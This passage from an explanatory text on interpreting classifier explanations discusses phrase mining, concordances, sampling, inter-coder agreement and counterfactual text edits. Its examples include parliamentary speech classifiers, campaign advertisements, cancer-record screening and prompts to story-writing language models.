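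The explanation is believable, but one comment can only illustrate it. If it is right, words of complaint should appear near "announcers" more often in comments from winning moments than in comments from losing ones. Counting the words near "announcers" in each group could test this.

They also used a parser to group words into short phrases and scored the phrases with SHAP. "Game" scored slightly negative, at −0.006, and "bad game" scored −0.022, so the phrase may explain why "game" leans towards losing. But phrases are rarer than words. "Bad game" appeared when phrases had to occur in at least two comments, but with a minimum of 100, only single words remained. All these scores explain a rather weak model, with a mean squared error of 0.074. Always predicting 0.5 would give an error of 0.083 if the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

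### Explaining "problems" with phrases

Qu and colleagues went beyond counting single neighbours by writing a program that finds informative phrases around a puzzling word. They then tested whether the phrases help people understand why the word is on the list.

They trained a separate logistic regression for each of five product categories, using 200,000 reviews per category, half with one star and half with five. To find puzzling words automatically, they replaced a reader's intuition with BART, a language model that can estimate how well one piece of text follows from another. They used it to estimate how likely a word was to be positive in Amazon reviews of a given category. For 600 words, each rated by five people, BART's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the human ratings. A word counted as puzzling if BART's estimate disagreed with the regression about whether the word was positive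 or negative, or didn't clearly favour either.

The phrase-mining program then works as follows:

1. It takes the training reviews of one class that contain the word.
2. In each review, it grows a phrase around the word, up to five words to the left and five to the right, and has BART estimate how clearly each version expresses the class.
3. It keeps the shortest phrase to which BART gives a probability above 0.8, if there is one.
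4. From all the phrases it has kept, it selects the most frequent, then adds others that are frequent but differ in meaning from those already selected.

Without the last condition, "no problems", "had no problems" and "no problems at all" could fill the list. For "problems", the program found "no more problems" and "without any problems" in positive reviews, and "problems with" and "problems since" in negative ones. For "money", it found "worth the money" and "good value for money" in positive reviews, and "waste of money" and "want my money back" in negative ones. A word cloud for "money" could show "want" and "back", but readers would have to guess that the two words belong together.

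The program keeps only phrases that BART rates as clearly positive or negative, so its explanations are bound to look sensible. But it doesn't check that they account for most of the word's uses. For example, if "problems" were also common in positive reviews because buyers had copied in a seller's standard request to "contact us with any problems", the program might never show this.

In the experiment, 300 people each judged four puzzling words. For each word, they decided whether it pointed to positive or negative reviews, listed ways reviewers might use it, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. Participants didn't know that the correct answer to the last question was always yes.

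Fifty people worked without any help. They got the direction right 50% of the time, and both the direction and the question about evidence right 25% of the time, which is what coin tosses would achieve. The other five groups of 50 had different tools. Some saw 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word. Others saw up to five phrases for each class, with sample reviews for each phrase. A third tool was a pie chart of how many of the reviews containing the word were positive and how many were negative. The table shows which groups did significantly better than the people without tools:

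| Tools | Direction of the word | Direction and evidence | Valid uses listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | No (p = 0.056) | Yes |
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviews and pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phrases and pie chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Qu and colleagues conclude that the two combinations worked best. Both led to more correct judgements than any single tool and made people rate the system as more understandable, helpful and trustworthy. Phrases with the pie chart were the only choice that improved all three results in the table. This is weak evidence that they work better than reviews with the pie chart, because the significance tests compared each group only with the people who had no tools.

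The pie chart's success should be discounted somewhat, because the chart shows whether a word occurs mostly in positive or negative reviews, which for most words reveals the direction of the weight. People who saw only the chart answered quickly and often correctly, but they were no better than the group without tools at describing how reviewers use the word, and they didn't find the chart helpful or trustworthy. Qu and colleagues worry, with good reason, that numbers alone can lead people to accept a model's behaviour without understanding it.

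Phrases alone don't show how common each one is. Participants saw up to five for each class, so "no more problems" and "problems since" looked equally typical. The combined version also gave the number of reviews containing each phrase. A co-occurrence cloud should similarly show how many texts in each class contain the chosen word, or the positive and negative clouds will look like equally strong evidence.

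None of the tools made people more confident. Average confidence stayed near the middle of the scale in every group, even where judgements had clearly improved. Moderate confidence was appropriate for people who saw only the pie chart.

The participants listed 3,447 uses, most of them examples of what a reviewer might write. In 56 cases, they reasoned about why someone would mention a thing at all. One pointed out that people are seldom happy just because a product works, which would explain why "works" can be evidence of a negative review. Counting neighbouring words can't recover that reason, because it concerns what satisfied buyers leave out of their reviews.

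The experiment tested phrases and whole reviews, in their original word order. None of the six groups saw a cloud of single neighbouring words, so the evidence for clouds is indirect, and they may well be less effective.

### What neighbour counts leave out

A word cloud takes neighbouring words out of the text and doesn't show which ones occurred together. If "no", "more", "without" and "any" surround "problems", a reader who knows English will assemble "no more problems" and "without any problems". But the words could also come from "more problems without any warning" and "no refund, more problems". The reader chooses the version that makes sense, much as people invent reasons for a highlighted word.

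Counting neighbouring words works worst for negation, because the meaning depends on which word "no" applies to. "No problems" and "no end of problems" both add one to the count for "no", and so does "No manual, and problems from day one" if the window is wide enough. The 15 negative sentences with both words in the invented example could be like the last two, or they could say "no problems for the first week". A parser can help by counting "no" only where it is grammatically attached to "problems", though it would still miss negation in other forms, such as "I kept waiting for problems".

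Counting neighbouring words also leaves out who is speaking. "The seller promised no problems" puts the same neighbours around "problems" as a buyer's own praise. In the Swedish speeches that Saynova and colleagues studied, a cloud with "billion" and "government" around "tax cuts" would not help the analyst tell an attack from a promise. Sarcasm is even harder to detect. One of the posts that ChatGPT misclassified in tests by Chapagain and colleagues says that of course everyone loves the writer being queer, followed by an eye-roll. A count would record "loves" as a neighbour of "queer" and make the post look cheerful. In cases like these, the analyst needs to read the passages themselves in a concordance.

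Even a perfect description of a word's neighbours describes the texts rather than the classifier. The phrases that Qu and colleagues found explain well why training gave "problems" a positive weight, but their classifiers could not use "no more" in any review.

With a transformer, an analyst can make the counts reflect the model's behaviour a little more closely. The analyst groups a word's occurrences by whether their attribution scores are positive or negative, instead of by whether the review is, and counts the neighbouring words in each group. For example, "price" might be common near "cheap" when its score is positive and "plastic" when its score is negative, which would suggest that the model distinguishes the two uses. This is still only a correlation, since the model could be responding to another word that tends to appear in the same reviews as "plastic".

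## Reading the passages and testing the interpretation

In the Swedish speeches that Saynova and colleagues studied, "tax cuts" was probably a top word for the Social Democrats because they attacked the Moderates' tax policy. Reading the speeches can confirm this, but the classifier may be responding to the phrase rather than the attack. To find out, the analyst has to edit the speeches and run the classifier again.

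### Drawing a concordance

A concordance lists the passages that contain a word, each with the text around it. To interpret an explanation, an analyst also needs to know who is speaking and what score the word got in each passage. In these four invented lines for "tax cuts", a positive score pushes the model towards the Social Democrats:

| Speaker | Passage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrat A | "Patients are paying for the government's tax cuts with longer queues" | +0.12 |
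| Social Democrat B | "We supported tax cuts for pensioners last year" | +0.10 |
| Moderate C | "Our tax cuts helped people back into work" | −0.01 |
| Moderate D | "My opponent talks of nothing but tax cuts for the rich" | +0.11 |

The first line fits the idea that the Social Democrats attack tax cuts. In the second, a Social Democrat defends tax cuts, and the phrase gets almost the same score. In the fourth, a Moderate repeats an opponent's accusation, and the phrase pushes the model towards the wrong party.

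The passages should come from the part of each text that the model received. In *XAI in Computational Linguistics*, the study of the Slovenian parliament, the language models received only the first 512 tokens of a speech, and more than 60% of the speeches were longer. A passage from the end of a long speech can't explain the model's output on that speech, though it can show how a member uses a word.

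### What a sample can show

A common word may occur in thousands of passages, so readers usually need a sample. Reading only the highest-scoring passages shows just the clearest examples, so the sample should include each class and both high and low scores. It should also cover many speakers, with no more than one or two passages from each, because 20 passages by one member are evidence about that member, not the party.

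To estimate a percentage for the whole collection from a sample of this kind, an analyst has to weight each group by its size. Suppose a word has a high score in 100 passages and a low one in 900. An analyst reads 20 from each group and finds 16 attacks among the high-scoring passages and 4 among the low-scoring ones. Half of the 40 passages read are attacks, but the low-scoring group is nine times as large, so the estimate for the whole collection is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%.

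A use that never turns up in the sample may still be fairly common. If its true share is p, the chance that 20 random passages all miss it is (1 − p)²⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.139. So after 20 passages without a case, the true share could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering this limit to 5% takes 59 passages without a case, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

Supporting the claim "Social Democrats never praise tax cuts" takes far more reading than supporting "Social Democrats often attack tax cuts". A quicker way to test the first claim is to search for phrases likely to appear in exceptions, such as "our tax cuts" or "supported tax cuts". One genuine exception refutes the claim, but this kind of search can't show how common exceptions are.

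### Coding the uses

Next, the analyst sorts the passages into categories. For "tax cuts", these might be attack, support, neutral mention, someone else's words and unclear. The analyst should settle the categories on a few trial passages before reading the main sample, because otherwise they tend to drift towards whatever the analyst hopes to find. Two people should code the same passages separately, without seeing the scores, because a coder who knows that a phrase scored high will look for a reason.

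Simple agreement between coders can look better than it is. Suppose two coders both call 70 of 100 passages attacks, both call 15 something else, and disagree on the other 15. They agree on 85%, but when most passages are attacks, two people who guessed would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If one coder found 78 attacks and the other 77, then pₑ = 0.78 × 0.77 + 0.22 × 0.23 = 0.65, and kappa is only 0.57. The 15 disputed passages deserve a second reading, because the coders may have disagreed over a vague category or a vague speaker.

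Agreement on one question doesn't show that annotators would agree on another. Reyes (2026), in *AI Explainability in Classifying Political Speeches and Interviews*, studied a BERT classifier that tells speeches by US politicians from interviews with them. Seven annotators labelled the texts with a multi-rater kappa of 0.956. But it is easy to see whether a text is an interview. The same people might agree much less about the function of "well" or "you" in a particular sentence.

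Some disagreement is normal when people explain texts. *Explanation Variability in Text Classification* (Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues, 2026) compared human explanations with those of language models and found that the models' explanations were not systematically more variable than the human ones.

### A Finnish classifier and 438 readers

Tarkka, Elo and colleagues (2026), in *Do all politicians sound the same?*, combined word scores with a good deal of reading. They collected 252,389 speeches by members of the Finnish parliament from 2000 to 2021 and trained FinBERT, a Finnish version of BERT, to predict which of eight parties each speaker belonged to. They replaced the parties' names with a placeholder so that the model couldn't rely on them. Its F1 averaged 0.66 over five training runs, compared with 0.58 for a simpler classifier that counted words.

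They also gave the task to 438 people. The first 166 were mostly university students, and the rest answered after the national broadcaster shared the questionnaire. Each person read five speeches from a set of 100 that the model had not been trained on, chose a party for each and marked the words that had influenced the choice. The people were right 30% of the time and the model 62%. Guessing at random among eight parties would be right 12.5% of the time.

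| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 21% | 9% |
| Person wrong | 42% | 28% |

The comparison isn't quite even, because the model had learned from other speeches by many of the same members and could recognise their habits, whereas the readers could see party names. At least 80% of readers identified the party correctly for only six speeches, and four of those included the party's name.

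To see what the model relied on, Tarkka and colleagues calculated SHAP scores and examined 20 random speeches from each party. Many of the highlighted phrases matched the parties' known interests, such as peat and forestry for the Centre Party and abortion for the Christian Democrats. The surname "Zyskowicz" was a cue for the Social Democrats. The researchers explain that the Social Democrats often name members of the National Coalition, the party they set themselves against.

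Reading the passages also exposed a leak in the data that a list of verbs would probably not reveal. Only two of the eight parties, the Finns and the Christian Democrats, have plural names. When the placeholder was the subject of a plural verb, the model could narrow the missing name down to those two.

Some cues were hard to explain. Almost every speech begins with *Arvoisa puhemies* ("Honoured chairman"), yet all or part of this greeting was a cue for every party at least once. In one speech by a Green member, "Honoured" had the highest score of any word. Some variants of the greeting make sense as cues. The Finns say "Esteemed chairman" more than other parties do, and "Mr" or "Mrs" reveals who was in the chair, which hints at the date. Tarkka and colleagues found no reason for the plain version. The score for "Honoured" may include a share of its interaction with other words in the speech,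 since Shapley values divide interactions among the words involved.

### One member's habits

*Sen tähden minusta tässä* ("because of that I think here") was a strong cue for the Centre Party. The exact phrase occurs only once in the training speeches, in a speech by a Christian Democrat. Its first two words, *sen tähden*, occur 1,190 times, and one Centre member, Timo Kalli, said 213 of them. Tarkka and colleagues conclude that the model learned to associate Kalli's habit with the party.

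This is plausible. The Centre Party gave roughly a fifth of all the speeches. If the other 977 uses are spread across the parties in proportion to their speeches, Kalli's uses raise the Centre's share of *sen tähden* from about 20% to about 34%. The phrase would then be a useful but hardly decisive clue. But the counts only show what the model could have learned. A direct test would be to replace *sen tähden* with a synonym such as *siksi* in speeches by other members and check whether the predicted probability of the Centre Party falls.

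The Green sample has a more serious problem, because 16 of its 20 speeches came from one member, Erkki Pulliainen. He gave 4,525 speeches, the most of anyone in the collection, but this is at most 23% of the Greens' total. He is probably overrepresented because the researchers sampled only speeches that the model had classified correctly with a probability above 90%, which favours speakers whose speeches are easy to classify. Cues such as "peculiarly" and "so in other words" therefore reflect Pulliainen's playful style more than they reflect the Greens.

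The sample contains only four speeches by other Green members. Even if these four had been chosen at random, a kind of cue that appears in none of them could still occur in up to 53% of the other members' speeches. Limiting the sample to one speech per member would have made it far more informative about the party. Tarkka and colleagues noticed the imbalance because they checked who was speaking, which a list of top words doesn't show.

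### Shaded advertisements and unread lists

*Learning from Machines* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2022) shows the words in context from the start. Jacobs-Harukawa trained classifiers to recognise which US presidential campaign had placed a Facebook advertisement, scored the words with integrated gradients, and printed advertisements in full with the scores as shading, so readers see "defeat Donald Trump" as a phrase in a sentence.

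The shading for one Biden advertisement changed with the set of candidates being compared. In a classifier trained on Biden's and Trump's advertisements, all of "defeat Donald Trump" counted as evidence for Biden. In a classifier trained on 11 Democratic candidates, "Donald Trump" still did, but "defeat" counted against Biden. Calling "defeat" a Biden word therefore makes no sense without naming the rivals. A concordance also needs passages from the other classes, because a word's score depends partly on its use there.

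Jacobs-Harukawa also trained new classifiers on only the highest-scoring tenth of the words in each advertisement. These classifiers were at least as accurate as the ones trained on full texts. For the Biden advertisement in the comparison of 11 Democrats, the highest-scoring words include "grateful", "Trump", "Republicans", "nation" and "believed". Jacobs-Harukawa thinks most people would struggle to name the candidate from such fragments, so a person may need far more of the text than a model does.

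For its language model, *XAI in Computational Linguistics* ranks each word from the Slovenian parliament by the most extreme Shapley value it got in any single speech, so an analyst can start by reading that speech. Two forms of the Slovenian word for "jokes", *vici* and *vice*, are among the strongest signs of a left-wing speaker, but one member complaining about jokes in one speech could account for both. The study does explain one odd word on its simpler classifier's list, "Grims", which points to the left because left-wing members often mention Branko Grims, a right-wing opponent of immigration.

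Reyes grouped words by type and does not report reading individual passages. The four groups were personal pronouns, interjections, discourse markers such as "however", and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives). In each group, the average size of the SHAP scores differed significantly between speeches and interviews. Reyes then masked the names of people, places and organisations and trained a second model. Its accuracy was almost the same, 97.4% compared with 98.1% for the first, but only the pronouns still showed a significant difference. The second model evidently reached this accuracy without much of what seemed to explain the first model's predictions.

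A concordance would help with both models. Reyes's list of interjections includes "see", "thank" and "kid" because each can serve as one. In political texts, "see" is probably an ordinary verb most of the time, and reading 50 passages would show how often. The second model's highest-scoring tokens include fragments such as "contra", "ceptive" and "ita", and "ita" is on the lists for both speeches and interviews. A concordance would show which words "ita" came from, which readers need to know to interpret it.

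### When a reading is only a good story

Reading the passages reveals facts that a word list leaves out, such as who is speaking, whom they are attacking and whether they are quoting someone. But people can find a reason for almost anything. In the Finnish questionnaire, 28 people read a speech by a Social Democrat about "where this whole union, where the euro is headed". Almost all of them marked that phrase as a clue to the speaker's party. Twelve chose the Finns Party, seven the Social Democrats and four the Left Alliance, so readers took the same words as evidence for at least three parties.

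Knowing a lot about politics may not protect readers from this. People who rated their own political knowledge highly were no more accurate than others, although people tended to be less confident when they were wrong.

Researchers can also read too much into a highlight. In the Biden advertisement, Jacobs-Harukawa cautiously suggests that "put your faith", "I'm grateful" and "our nation" may point to a style with roots in Christian morality. That is reasonable, but in the classifier for the 11 Democrats, the highest score was on a colon, which has nothing to do with faith or humility. Jacobs-Harukawa also mentions an image classifier that learned to recognise Elizabeth Warren's advertisements by a black border at the bottom, and if the classifier had relied on an equally irrelevant word, someone would probably have read a political meaning into it.

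An easy check is to mix the top words with decoys, which are equally common words that scored near zero, and ask readers to explain all of them without knowing which are which. If the explanations for the decoys sound just as good, a good explanation for a top word is weak evidence.

An interpretation should also be tested on passages that nobody has read yet, because it was made to fit the passages that inspired it. If the Social Democrats mention tax cuts mainly to attack them, most of the next 50 random passages by Social Democrats should be attacks, and the share should be clearly lower among the Moderates.

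### Keeping the word and changing its context

Coding shows how people use a word, but not whether the model takes that use into account. To test this, an analyst can keep the word and change its context, or keep the context and change the word. The first invented line about tax cuts could give these versions:

| Edit | Sentence | If the model relies on the phrase | If the model relies on the attack |
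|---|---|---|---|
| New context | "Patients are grateful for the government's tax cuts and the shorter queues" | Probability stays about the same | Probability falls |
| New wording | "Patients are paying for the government's lower taxes with longer queues" | Probability falls | Probability stays about the same |
| Unrelated change | "Families are paying for the government's tax cuts with longer queues" | Probability stays about the same | Probability stays about the same |

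If the model's probability for the Social Democrats falls after both of the first two edits, the model probably uses the phrase and the attack together. The unrelated change shows how much the output changes just because the sentence was edited.

These edits leave a normal sentence, unlike the deletions used to compute comprehensiveness scores. But "grateful" and "shorter" may affect the model's output on their own, so the analyst should try several wordings in passages by different speakers and look at both the average change and the exceptions.

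Sometimes a change in circumstances can test an interpretation without anyone editing the text. As Tarkka and colleagues recount, Hirst, Riabinin and Graham (2010) trained a classifier on speeches from one Canadian parliament, and its performance collapsed when they tested it on another in which the governing and opposition parties had swapped roles. The test suggests that the classifier had mostly learned to tell attack from defence, although a list of its top words might have looked like a summary of two ideologies.

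### "Progression" in cancer records

In *Deep Learning Models to Screen Electronic Health Records*, Lambert, Khan and colleagues (2025) edited medical records by hand to see what a classifier responded to. The classifier flags doctors' notes that report cancer progression, meaning that a tumour has grown or spread, in patients with advanced breast or colorectal cancer. In a test on newer patients, the breast cancer version found 94% of the notes that reported progression, and 79% of the notes it flagged did report it.

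They chose 12 notes with predicted probabilities near 0, 0.5 or 1, and replaced words with nonsense such as "XXXXXX" or added new words. The most influential word was "progression". In one breast cancer note, removing it from an early passage lowered the probability from above 0.99 to below 0.01. In a colorectal cancer note, removing the first two occurrences lowered the probability from 0.99 to 0.08, although four more remained later in the note. The word's position therefore matters a great deal, and a concordance for this model should record how far into the note each passage appears.

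The effect of adding words was much less regular. None of these four notes originally mentioned "progression", and the table shows the probability after each addition:

| Added text | Breast note 1 | Breast note 3 | Colorectal note 1 | Colorectal note 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "progression" in the first sentence | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| "progression" twice | 0.79 | 0.21 | below 0.01 | 0.96 |
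| "disease is progressing" in the first sentence | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| "relapse" in the first sentence | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.33 | below 0.01 |
| "recurrence" in the first sentence | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.39 |

Adding "relapse" brought the probability to 0.94 in one note and left it below 0.01 in another, so no single score for the word could describe all four results. In two of the notes, adding "progression" twice gave a lower probability than adding it once, though the word's position may explain part of this. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the effect of a word depends on the other words in the note.

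They also kept the word and changed its context by adding "no evidence of progression" or "has not progressed yet". The probability in the same four notes was then at most 0.22, compared with 0.59 to 0.86 for "progression" alone. If the phrases were in a similar position, this is good evidence that the negation affected the model's output, at least in these notes.

Two of the four notes described real progression without using the word. One patient had got worse and entered palliative care, and another needed different chemotherapy after a sharp rise in a blood marker. The model gave these notes probabilities of 0.04 and below 0.01. A concordance for "progression" would contain neither note, so the search for counterexamples should include some texts from the class that lack the word.

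Twelve notes are enough to refute a simple rule such as "the word 'progression' always produces a high probability", but too few to show how often the model ignores a negation. The researchers also edited the notes for only one of their models.

### Edits to prompts

A language model that writes text can give a different answer each time, so an analyst has to run every edited version repeatedly. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) had two small language models write a story for each of a set of news headlines. A separate classifier then labelled the stories as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. The researchers chose headlines that usually led to right-leaning stories, masked words in them and ran each version ten times. A word counted as an explanation if masking it left fewer than five right-leaning stories out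 of ten.

One headline reported that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had challenged Trump to a debate. Given the full headline, the model OLMo wrote right-leaning stories in eight of ten runs. It wrote none when "Trump" was masked, which is easy to explain, and one when "to" was masked. A reader would be unlikely to guess that "to" mattered almost as much as "Trump".

Ten runs is a small sample for this purpose. If a headline leads to right-leaning stories 60% of the time, there is a 17% chance that fewer than five of the ten stories will lean right, even when the mask has no effect. A ten-word headline of this kind would yield one or two false explanations on average.

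Goethals and colleagues were therefore right to test the words on new headlines. They took the 20 words that most consistently produced right-leaning stories and picked the 100 new headlines that contained them most often. OLMo's stories for these were right-leaning 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines. The difference could come from the topics, since headlines that contain "Netanyahu" cover different events from headlines that don't.

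A second test mostly removes this objection. It replaced the 20 words with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit" and "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", and the share of right-leaning stories fell from 49.8% to 31.4%. The events were the same, so the wording must have made a difference. But the test didn't try synonyms for other words in the same headlines, so it can't show how much of the fall was due to these particular 20.

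Another of their experiments included such a comparison. The prompts were longer, and the researchers looked for sentences that made the resulting stories negative. Paraphrasing the sentences their method picked out lowered the average negativity from 0.39 to 0.28. Paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31, so most of the drop did not depend on which sentences they paraphrased.
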